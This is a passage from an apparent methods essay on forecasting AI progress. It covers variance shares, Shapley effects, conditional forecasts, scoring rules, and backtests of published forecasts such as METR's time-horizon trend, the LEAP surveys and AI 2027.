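Compute and algorithms could easily rise or fall together, although the illustration has so far treated the inputs as independent. More investment pays for larger training runs and for more experiments, which help researchers find better algorithms. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two inputs, the variance rises from 14.4 to 17.6, and the 80% range widens to between 26 and 44,000 times. The extra 3.2, which is 18% of the new total, comes from cases where both inputs are high or both are low, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

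The correlation could also be negative, because overestimating past compute growth makes past algorithmic progress look slower. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the variance to 11.2. Both effects can be present at once, the negative one in measurements of the past and the positive one in how the future unfolds. Simulating each cause separately is therefore safer than guessing a single correlation.

The same reasoning links the pace of algorithms, a, to the effect of each tenfold step, b. If each step has a larger effect, fewer steps must have occurred to produce the past trend in the horizon. A correlation of −0.5 between a and b, with the other inputs independent, lowers the variance from 14.4 to 9.9. That reduction is nearly as large as the one from learning the pace of algorithms exactly, and it requires no new measurement. The version of the illustration that treats the inputs as independent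 therefore probably overstates the spread.

Correlation also changes what the shares mean. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that Sobol indices no longer divide the variance into individual and interaction effects when inputs depend on one another. With the correlation of 0.5 between compute and algorithms, the first-order shares in the illustration add up to 124%. The two shares overlap because learning how fast algorithms improve also tells us something about compute, and vice versa.

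Shapley effects remove the overlap. They come from a rule in game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. We imagine learning the inputs one at a time and record how much additional variance each one explains. We repeat this for every possible order and average the results. Algorithms explain 49% of the variance if we learn them before compute, but only another 22% if we learn them after. The average is about 35%, and a portion of the small interactions with b brings it to 36%.

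| Input | First-order share, correlation 0.5 | Shapley effect, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (a) | 49% | 36% |
| Doublings per tenfold step (b) | 23% | 25% |
| Compute (c) | 35% | 22% |
| Jumps (J) | 13% | 13% |
| Present level (m) | 5% | 5% |
| Sum before rounding | 124% | 100% |

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%, which makes them convenient for a report, but they don't measure causes. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives an example in which the result depends only on one input, and a second input is correlated with the first but does not appear in the formula. The second input still receives a Shapley effect of half the squared correlation, or 12.5% at a correlation of 0.5. The paper also shows that in a linear model with normally distributed inputs, two perfectly correlated inputs always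 get equal shares, however different their coefficients are. A Shapley effect near zero does mean that an input hardly matters, but a forecaster can't tell from a large one whether to study that input or another it is correlated with.

### Splitting the forecast into two cases

An input can also be uncertain because two quite different futures are possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that algorithmic efficiency will grow by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.55, perhaps because AI speeds up research. The mean is 10.05 doublings with a variance of 14.4 in the slower case, as before, and 15.0 doublings with a variance of 19.4 in the faster case. The variance is larger in the faster case because the error in b multiplies more growth in effective compute.

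The average variance within the two cases is 16.9. Their means each lie about 2.5 doublings from the overall mean, which adds 6.1. The total variance is therefore 23.0, and 27% of it comes from the difference between the cases. Finding out whether algorithmic progress had doubled would narrow the 80% range only from about ±6.1 to ±5.3 doublings on average.

That 27% depends on the probability of the faster case. If the forecaster gives it a 10% chance, the total variance is 17.1 and only 13% of it comes from the difference between the cases, even though the two cases are as far apart as before. People who disagree about a scenario's share of the variance may therefore be disagreeing about its probability. The combined distribution has a single peak here because the ranges for the two cases overlap so much, so a reader could not tell from a chart of it that the forecast came from two different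 assumptions.

### What it is worth to learn an input

Variance shares can make research look more useful than it would be. In the original illustration, knowing exactly how fast algorithms will improve removes 35% of the variance. But the width of the range depends on the square root of the remaining variance, so the 80% range shrinks by only a fifth, from ±4.9 to ±3.9 doublings. If algorithms improved at the average rate, the horizon would grow between about 70 and 16,000 times, compared with 36 to 31,000 before.

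| What the forecaster learns | 80% range, in doublings |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | ±4.9 |
| Pace of algorithms to within half the previous error | ±4.2 |
| Pace of algorithms exactly | ±3.9 |
| Pace of algorithms and b, both exactly | ±2.9 |

Halving the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress gives about three quarters of the benefit of knowing it perfectly. It is also much more realistic, because no measurement made today can reveal the average pace over the next three years. If half of the variance in that estimate comes from poor measurement of the past and half from changes still to come, perfect data on the past would narrow the range only to ±4.4.

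Correlation can make a measurement more useful. In the version where compute and algorithms rise together, learning the pace of algorithms narrows the range from ±5.4 to ±3.8, because it also improves the estimate for compute. First-order shares correctly measure this benefit even when they add up to more than 100%. They therefore suit a forecaster choosing what to study, while Shapley effects suit a reader who wants a single division of the whole spread.

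Whether a measurement is worth making also depends on how much work it takes and how people will use the result. Uncertainty about today's horizon accounts for only 6% of the variance, but METR could reduce it within months by adding tasks. Even a much narrower range has no practical value for someone whose plan would be the same at 100-fold and 10,000-fold growth.

### Why a share describes the model

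Each source's share of the spread depends on the length of the forecast, as Hawkins and Sutton found for the climate. The next table extends the illustration to other forecast lengths, assuming that the mean and variance of the gain from jumps grow in proportion to time.

| Source | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 19% | 35% | 39% |
| Doublings per tenfold step | 16% | 28% | 31% |
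| Jumps | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| Compute | 7% | 13% | 14% |
| Present level | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| Interactions | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The error in the present level stays the same size, so its share of the spread falls from 30% to 2%. Uncertainty about the gain from jumps grows over time, but more slowly than uncertainty from the growth rate, because years with more and less gain than expected can cancel out, while an error in the growth rate has the same direction every year.

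The ranking also depends on how the forecaster divides the inputs. If the forecaster splits algorithms into two independent parts with equal variances, better data and better training recipes, each part gets about 18%. The largest single source is then b, at 28%, although the forecast has not changed. Combining compute and algorithms would give that single input 48%. The shares from two published models are comparable only if both models divide progress in roughly the same way.

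Widening an input's range raises its share of the spread. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic efficiency, tenfold a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, corresponds to a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Using these values in the illustration raises algorithms' share from 35% to 64% and the mean forecast to 14 doublings, well above the recent trend. To fit the past as well, the forecaster would have to lower b, for the reason given above. Conversely, an input whose range is too narrow will look unimportant, and one that the forecaster fixes at a single value or leaves out gets a share of zero.

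The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the result. The illustration counts doublings of the horizon. If we instead measure how many times longer the horizon becomes, holding b at 3 so that the calculation stays exact, the first-order share of algorithms drops from 51% to 9%, and interactions account for 88% of the variance. This is because a few runs in which every input is high produce so much growth that they dominate the variance, and no single input explains them.

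The shares change again when the question has a yes-or-no answer. In the illustration, the odds that the horizon will grow at least 1,000-fold are roughly even. For that question, algorithms have a share of about 23%, and interactions make up more than a third. Learning the value of one input changes the probability but seldom settles the answer. A forecaster should choose the scale that matches the decision before calculating shares. Doublings work best for general purposes, because a few extreme runs can't dominate the result.

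### Simulations, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A conditional forecast fixes one input or decision and gives a range for everything else. The forecaster could publish 10.05 ± 4.9 doublings for one rate of algorithmic progress and 15.0 ± 5.6 for the other, without saying how likely each rate is. Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast of a compute slowdown conditional on the assumption that software alone does not produce runaway progress, so readers who reject that assumption know the forecast doesn't apply.

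This form suits decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues argue that policymakers have underused forecasts partly because they can't learn from a forecast such as a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how events would unfold under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices.

However, conditions quickly become too numerous, since five inputs with three possible values each make 243 combinations. It is more practical to set conditions for only one or two decisions and simulate everything else within each case. Later, the forecaster can score only the case whose condition came true.

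Anyone making a conditional forecast should also state why the condition holds. In the version where compute and algorithms have a correlation of 0.5, suppose compute grows by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5. If we only observe this slower growth, it suggests weaker investment and slower algorithmic progress too, so the expected number of doublings falls to 7.6. If a law capped training runs but left research untouched, algorithms would keep their average pace, and we should expect 8.7 doublings. The two forecasts differ because the correlation describes how compute and algorithms usually vary together, and that relationship may not hold when a government intervenes.

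Another approach is to write separate scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, because governments prepare for serious contingencies even when they think them unlikely. A scenario can also include events that no formula covers. But without probabilities, nobody can calculate how much of the variance comes from each source, and the gap between the fastest and slowest scenarios depends on who wrote them.

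Scenario writers can also produce an extreme result without noticing, by combining assumptions that each look moderate. If every input in the illustration is one standard deviation above its mean, the horizon doubles 19 times and grows more than 500,000-fold. Only about 1% of simulation runs give a result that high, because independent inputs are rarely all high together. Writers can quickly check how unusual a scenario is by running its assumptions through the formula.

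A forecaster can use more than one of these methods. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could transform the economy. It includes a simulation with 10,000 samples, a second simulation with a more aggressive range for one input, and several scenarios side by side.

### Published sensitivity analyses and their critics

Tadepalli's is the most complete published division of the spread. It concerns whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers. In this model, AI must become cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do and able to do more of the tasks that still need people, and both must happen fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 draws.

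| What the forecaster learns | Share of the variance removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| How research time divides between short and long tasks | 2% |
| How well some research tasks can substitute for others | 2% |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0% |
| All of these except efficiency, together | 24% |

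Knowing efficiency alone removes 45% of the spread, and knowing all the other inputs together removes 24%. The remaining 31% disappears only when a forecaster knows efficiency and at least some of the other inputs. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to a sustained acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli concludes that measuring efficiency in frontier models would help most in answering the question.

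The time horizon gets a zero partly because its growth affects only the second condition, which central estimates meet by a wide margin, so changing the growth rate within its range rarely changes the answer. The range is also narrow, since it reflects METR's interval for the trend since 2023 and leaves out both the slower trend since 2019 and the faster one since 2024. The zero doesn't mean that anyone knows how fast the horizon will grow, and horizon growth would matter far more for a question about the level of capability in 2029.

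The 45% depends on equally debatable choices. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, one of them from image recognition, into a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. The model draws its inputs independently, although efficiency growth and the share of horizon growth due to software both depend on how fast algorithms improved. It also omits compute for experiments, which could be the tightest limit on AI research, so none of the spread can be attributed to it. Tadepalli acknowledges this omission and warns that 49% is the share of draws from chosen ranges in which the event occurs, not its probability.

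METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR tested the forecast by varying one source of error at a time, randomly altering the data 10,000 times for each and recomputing the date. The sources included the selection of tasks, the selection of models, chance differences between runs, errors in human timings and the settings of the curve fit. Together they gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using only the 2024–2025 trend gave an earlier date, possibly early 2027 or even late 2026.

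The choice of trend therefore mattered about as much as all the measured errors combined. In a note to its chart, METR itself attributes most of the uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between its tasks and real work, neither of which the chart includes. A reader who saw only the chart could conclude that more tasks and more models would remove most of the uncertainty about the date. Varying one source at a time also can't show how the sources interact.

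Davidson's model shows how far new inputs can move a result. An important input is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Open Philanthropy's report gives a best guess of four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight. *Takeoff speeds update* reports that the original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and raises the rate to about 12-fold. This change cuts the time needed to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude from ten years to less than four.

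The update also cut the estimated training requirement for human-level AI from 10^36 to about 10^32 operations, and moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to around 2030. Epoch AI describes the sensitivity analysis on the model's website as superficial. Even a thorough analysis would have missed this change if its ranges had excluded the updated values.

Changing the structure of a forecasting model can shift its forecast more than changing its inputs. The AI Futures Project's successive forecasts of when AI will fully automate coding allow a rough comparison of the two effects, though the milestone's definition changed slightly between forecasts.

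| Change | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| Main correction after an outside critique | About 9 months later |
| Rebuilt model, December 2025 | About 3–5 years later |
| Lifland's adjustment for errors and limits outside the model | About 1.5 years later |
| New data and revised inputs, April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier |

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters thanked the writer titotal for finding bugs and mistakes and estimated the effect of the main correction. They rebuilt the model a few months later, mostly to represent AI's effect on research better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the rebuild changed their views more than new evidence did. They also state that only some of the inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

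Eli Lifland then moved the median by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. The April revision moved the forecast earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that the two lead forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon, at 80% reliability, that full automation would require from three years to one year.

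A variance share calculated within any one of these models would not have included the three-to-five-year change from rebuilding it. Forecasters can include some of that uncertainty by writing two or three different formulas, giving each a probability and drawing one at random for each run. The choice of formula then becomes an input with its own variance share, calculated in the same way as the shares for the two rates of algorithmic progress. This method covers only formulas that somebody has thought of, so a manual allowance like Lifland's is still reasonable if the forecaster publishes the result with and without it.

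Sarma and colleagues call for independent teams to do more testing of influential forecasting models by challenging their main assumptions, publishing transparent sensitivity analyses and comparing the predictions with what happens.

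## Checking the method against forecasts that have come due

A forecaster can test a method by running it from an earlier date, using only the data that existed then, and comparing the result with what happened. Forecasts that other people published at the time are also useful, because nobody can adjust them once the outcome is known.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. An 80% interval should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. If nearly all the misses are on one side, the forecaster should shift the intervals and not just widen them.

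Anyone can get perfect coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals. A proper scoring rule prevents this, because people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule for intervals is

score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

where α is the probability left outside the interval, the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside, and a lower score is better. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours and the middle 60% ran from 15 to 40 hours, so α is 0.4. The table compares this interval with a wider, invented one, measuring widths and distances in doublings.

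| Interval | Width | Score if the outcome is 40 hours | Score if the outcome is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 10 to 60 hours | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.3 |

By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in November was about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the edge of the original interval and well below the revised guess, so the revision may have been too large. METR had changed its tasks by then, so neither forecast can be scored exactly.

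The median was probably low because it assumed too slow a growth rate. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this only to 24 because it was unclear whether growth had recently sped up. Going from about 5 hours to 40 in a year takes three doublings, or one every four months.

### Finding the input behind a miss

A forecaster can find out which input caused a miss by replacing one assumed value with the true one, keeping the rest and recalculating. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents that allows this for two questions. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about the end of 2025. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

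The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, so the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. That starting point was partly out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the wrong starting point therefore explains about half of the miss, and faster growth than forecast explains the rest.

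On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. The survey organizers gave the record as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Applying the forecast's gain in log-odds to 45% instead of 35% gives 71%, so the outdated starting point accounts for 9 of the 20 points by which the forecast was too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents also failed to extrapolate the trend, or expected laboratories to avoid publicizing high scores on a test of hacking.

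This method works only when someone knows both the forecaster's assumption and the true value. For training compute and algorithms, outsiders often know neither. Suppose a capability forecast was too low even though compute grew more slowly than assumed. Better algorithms, a jump in capability or a larger gain from each tenfold increase in compute must then have caused the miss and also made up for the slower compute growth. We can't tell from the outcome alone which of these was responsible.

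### Forecasts that covered three years or more

The best test of a three-year forecast comes from a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some of those forecasts came due by mid-2025. The forecasters were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes the tournament, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the forecasters assigned to what AI then achieved.

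| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes were surprises in the same direction. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities together. The experts' product for the four outcomes was about 65 times the superforecasters'. Across all 38 questions that had come due, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

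The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the machines captured 0.01 million.

A jump probably contributed to the Olympiad miss. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, during the forecast period, and one of them, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard. The cause of the other three misses is unknown, because we can't infer what participants assumed about compute or algorithms from the probabilities they gave for scores.

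Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. This result is less relevant to AI than it seems, because part of the rules' success came from questions about quantities that change slowly and rare events that didn't happen.

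Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) forecast the next five years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits it with foreseeing chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and then agents, and with putting the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 operations. It was therefore good on both compute and capabilities. Most of its claims were qualitative, so they can't show how wide a numerical range should have been.

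### Forecasts that relied on slower growth

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

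Reaching 3.4 hours by December would have meant doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate since 2019. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged in October that 6 hours by the end of the year was on track, which would be two doublings in eight months. An outdated growth rate is therefore a more likely explanation than one unusually strong model for why the record came so close to the medians within weeks.

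The experts' longer forecast implied much slower growth. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies one doubling every 23 months if it means the end of the year. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but converting both forecasts to a doubling time would have shown the difference before any outcome was known.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In log-odds, it rose by 3.2 in those nine months, three quarters of the rise Todd had forecast for the roughly four years between the end of 2026 and 2030.

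Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points instead of a doubling. The first is an error in the growth rate, and the second is an error in the shape of the curve. Both explanations are plausible, but a new method in 2026 could also have caused part of the rise. One benchmark can't separate these causes, because scores climb fastest in the middle of the scale anyway.

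A small benchmark can make a miss look more certain than it is. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% interval for that result runs from 12% to 62%, so this score alone is only weak evidence against the forecast. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is much stronger evidence that the experts' forecast was too low.

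Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Two surprises in mathematics

OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was running, so forecasts made before and after the announcement can be compared directly. The record on FrontierMath had been 2%, and o3 scored 24% in OpenAI's own tests. That was already higher than the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that this median was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result of 40.7%, while the median from people who answered after the announcement was about 10 points too high.

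The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but only because the two errors offset each other. The jump is an unusually secure explanation here, because respondents answered the same question a few weeks apart. The second group's error shows how easily people mistake a jump for the start of a faster trend.

Forecasters missed AI's first solution to a famous open problem by much more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, found by about 10,000 AI agents. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

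In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The score doesn't measure how early the event happened, so when a question has a distant deadline, the forecaster should also ask for a median date and score that.

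The likely cause is the conversion from benchmarks to research. The gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas turned out smaller than Todd had expected, unlike the gaps in software work. A jump may also have contributed, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. The researchers in the 2024 survey also had no past series of solved problems to extrapolate.

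### A method with a published backtest

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data before using one. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each later group by fitting every method to all the groups before it. The method they chose uses a straight line to predict a model's Elo from its release date, then an S-curve to predict its benchmark score from that Elo. Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores from release date alone.

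The table compares their February 2025 forecasts for January 2026 with the survey medians and the best scores at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

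If we express RE-Bench scores as a share of 1.67, the maximum the researchers assumed, the method's typical error on the three forecasts is 17 points. That is 1.8 times its error in the backtest. The survey's typical error is 12 points, which is lower only because its RE-Bench forecast was almost exact. Its forecasts for the other two benchmarks were slightly further off than the method's.

The backtest was too easy in two ways. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it was a weak test of forecasting eleven months ahead. Almost all the models in it also predated reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for inference compute. The RE-Bench miss fits that warning, but another possible cause is that METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models whose scores the forecast used.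 The official result covers only five of RE-Bench's seven problems.

The method and the survey both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The S-curve levels off at 100%, but the models in Epoch AI's tests had together solved only 87% of the problems. Too high a ceiling would make the curve climb too steeply near the top. Epoch AI also considers chance a possible cause, so attributing the error to the curve's shape is only a reasonable guess.

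### Forecasts that came too early

Public predictions about AI's effects have often been too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the predictions it follows, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

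The code and workforce predictions probably went wrong mainly in how they converted capability into real work. Benchmark scores in 2025 were mostly close to or above the survey medians, so slow growth in compute or algorithms is unlikely to have caused the error. But adoption forecasts can also be too low. Forecasters underestimated revenue in both 2025 and 2026. Superforecasters in LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two passed $100 billion in July.

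*AI 2027*, a scenario that begins in April 2025, had errors in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events that the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after it begins, would arrive after 32 months, in December 2027. The graders reached this estimate by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

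Individual predictions point to different causes:

- **Compute** grew mostly as predicted. The largest training run is a possible exception, because the graders think no company had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5 by early 2026, though they are very unsure.
- **SWE-bench Verified** rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had 85%. The survey and the backtested method also overestimated this benchmark, so the cause may lie in the test.
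- **AI's speed-up of research** got a very low grade mostly because the forecasters had overestimated its starting value. METR's trial that found a slowdown among programmers came out after the scenario, as the AI Futures Project explains. This is an error in conversion to real work.
- **Revenue** was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues' model had given a value that high a very low probability.

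The time horizon shows why one year of accurate forecasts can't confirm the shape of a curve. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% horizon was almost exactly on a central path from the scenario's timelines model. That path rises to about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If the true figure is near Todd's 6 hours, it is more than four doublings below the path. The model's growth rate for 2025 was about right, but its assumption that doublings would get much faster in 2026 was probably wrong.

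### How much the record can show

Many of these misses are not independent. LEAP, Todd, Cotra and the researchers surveyed in 2024 were all trying to predict the same companies' progress over much the same period. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information on average bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4. Ten misses in the same direction therefore don't prove that the next forecast will be too low as well. Coverage has the same problem when many people answer one question. In the AI Digest survey, 87% of the 80% intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the result, but these were 146 opinions about a single outcome.

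People also remember forecasts for being impressive or embarrassing. Todd names Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, but among thousands of public predictions, some will be right by chance. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately follows the loudest claims, so it has the opposite problem. The State of AI Report avoids this selection by grading all its predictions every year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Because the predictions had no stated probabilities, we can't tell from the 48% success rate whether they were overconfident.

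Grades can also make it easy to miss how few predictions have been settled. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines eight major predictions from an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade. Question wording also matters. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what percentage of panelists would judge progress "rapid" in 2030, but the published text treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 25%, however likely they think rapid progress is.

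Nardo argues that people who have predicted capabilities well may not do as well in the coming years, because politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops. *What 2026 Looks Like* wrongly predicted that AI propaganda would surge and that the internet would split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* expected China to centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Extending a trend can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt chip supplies.

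The evidence for this contrast is limited, since it comes from a few scenarios by overlapping groups. Some social forecasts also did well. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But the argument supports keeping political decisions separate, as in the compute scenarios. A good record on technical forecasts is evidence about what will happen if development continues, but much weaker evidence about whether governments will limit it.

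### Widening or shifting a new forecast

Before raising a new forecast because older ones underestimated growth, a forecaster should check whether it already includes that correction. Todd's forecasts improved once they used the faster trend. The illustration in the previous section already uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, so adding more growth would count the same evidence twice.

If the method hasn't changed, the forecaster should correct for only part of its past error. Suppose it was too low by 0.9 doublings a year on average in two separate periods, and chance typically moves a year's result by one doubling. If lasting biases are typically about 0.5 doublings a year, the share of the error to correct is

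0.5² / (0.5² + 1²/2) = one third

The forecast should therefore rise by 0.3 doublings a year, or 0.9 doublings over three years. With only one independent period, the share would be a fifth.

How wide the intervals should be depends on how often past intervals contained the outcome, counted across separate questions. If errors are roughly normal and centered, 80% intervals that contained only 60% of outcomes should have been 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times as wide. The intervals need a larger margin if the backtest used much shorter periods than the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues' error nearly doubled between the backtest and the real forecast. That comparison is only a rough guide because it rests on three outcomes, so rerunning a method on three-year periods is better where the data allow it.

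One person's range should also be wider if other informed people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. Including both makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large as one person's uncertainty alone. If the illustration's 80% range of ±4.9 doublings were one forecaster's opinion, including disagreement would widen it to ±6.9. A range that already includes several people's estimates doesn't need this increase.

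*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems have probably matched skilled human forecasters on one benchmark, so it is now easy to collect more forecasts. But running several AI systems on the same question still provides only one outcome to score.

A forecaster should also record the assumed growth in compute and improvement in algorithms, the probability of a jump, the curve, the conversion to real work, and the exact tests and tools. When the forecast comes due at the end of 2029, anyone can replace these values with the true ones wherever laboratories have disclosed them.
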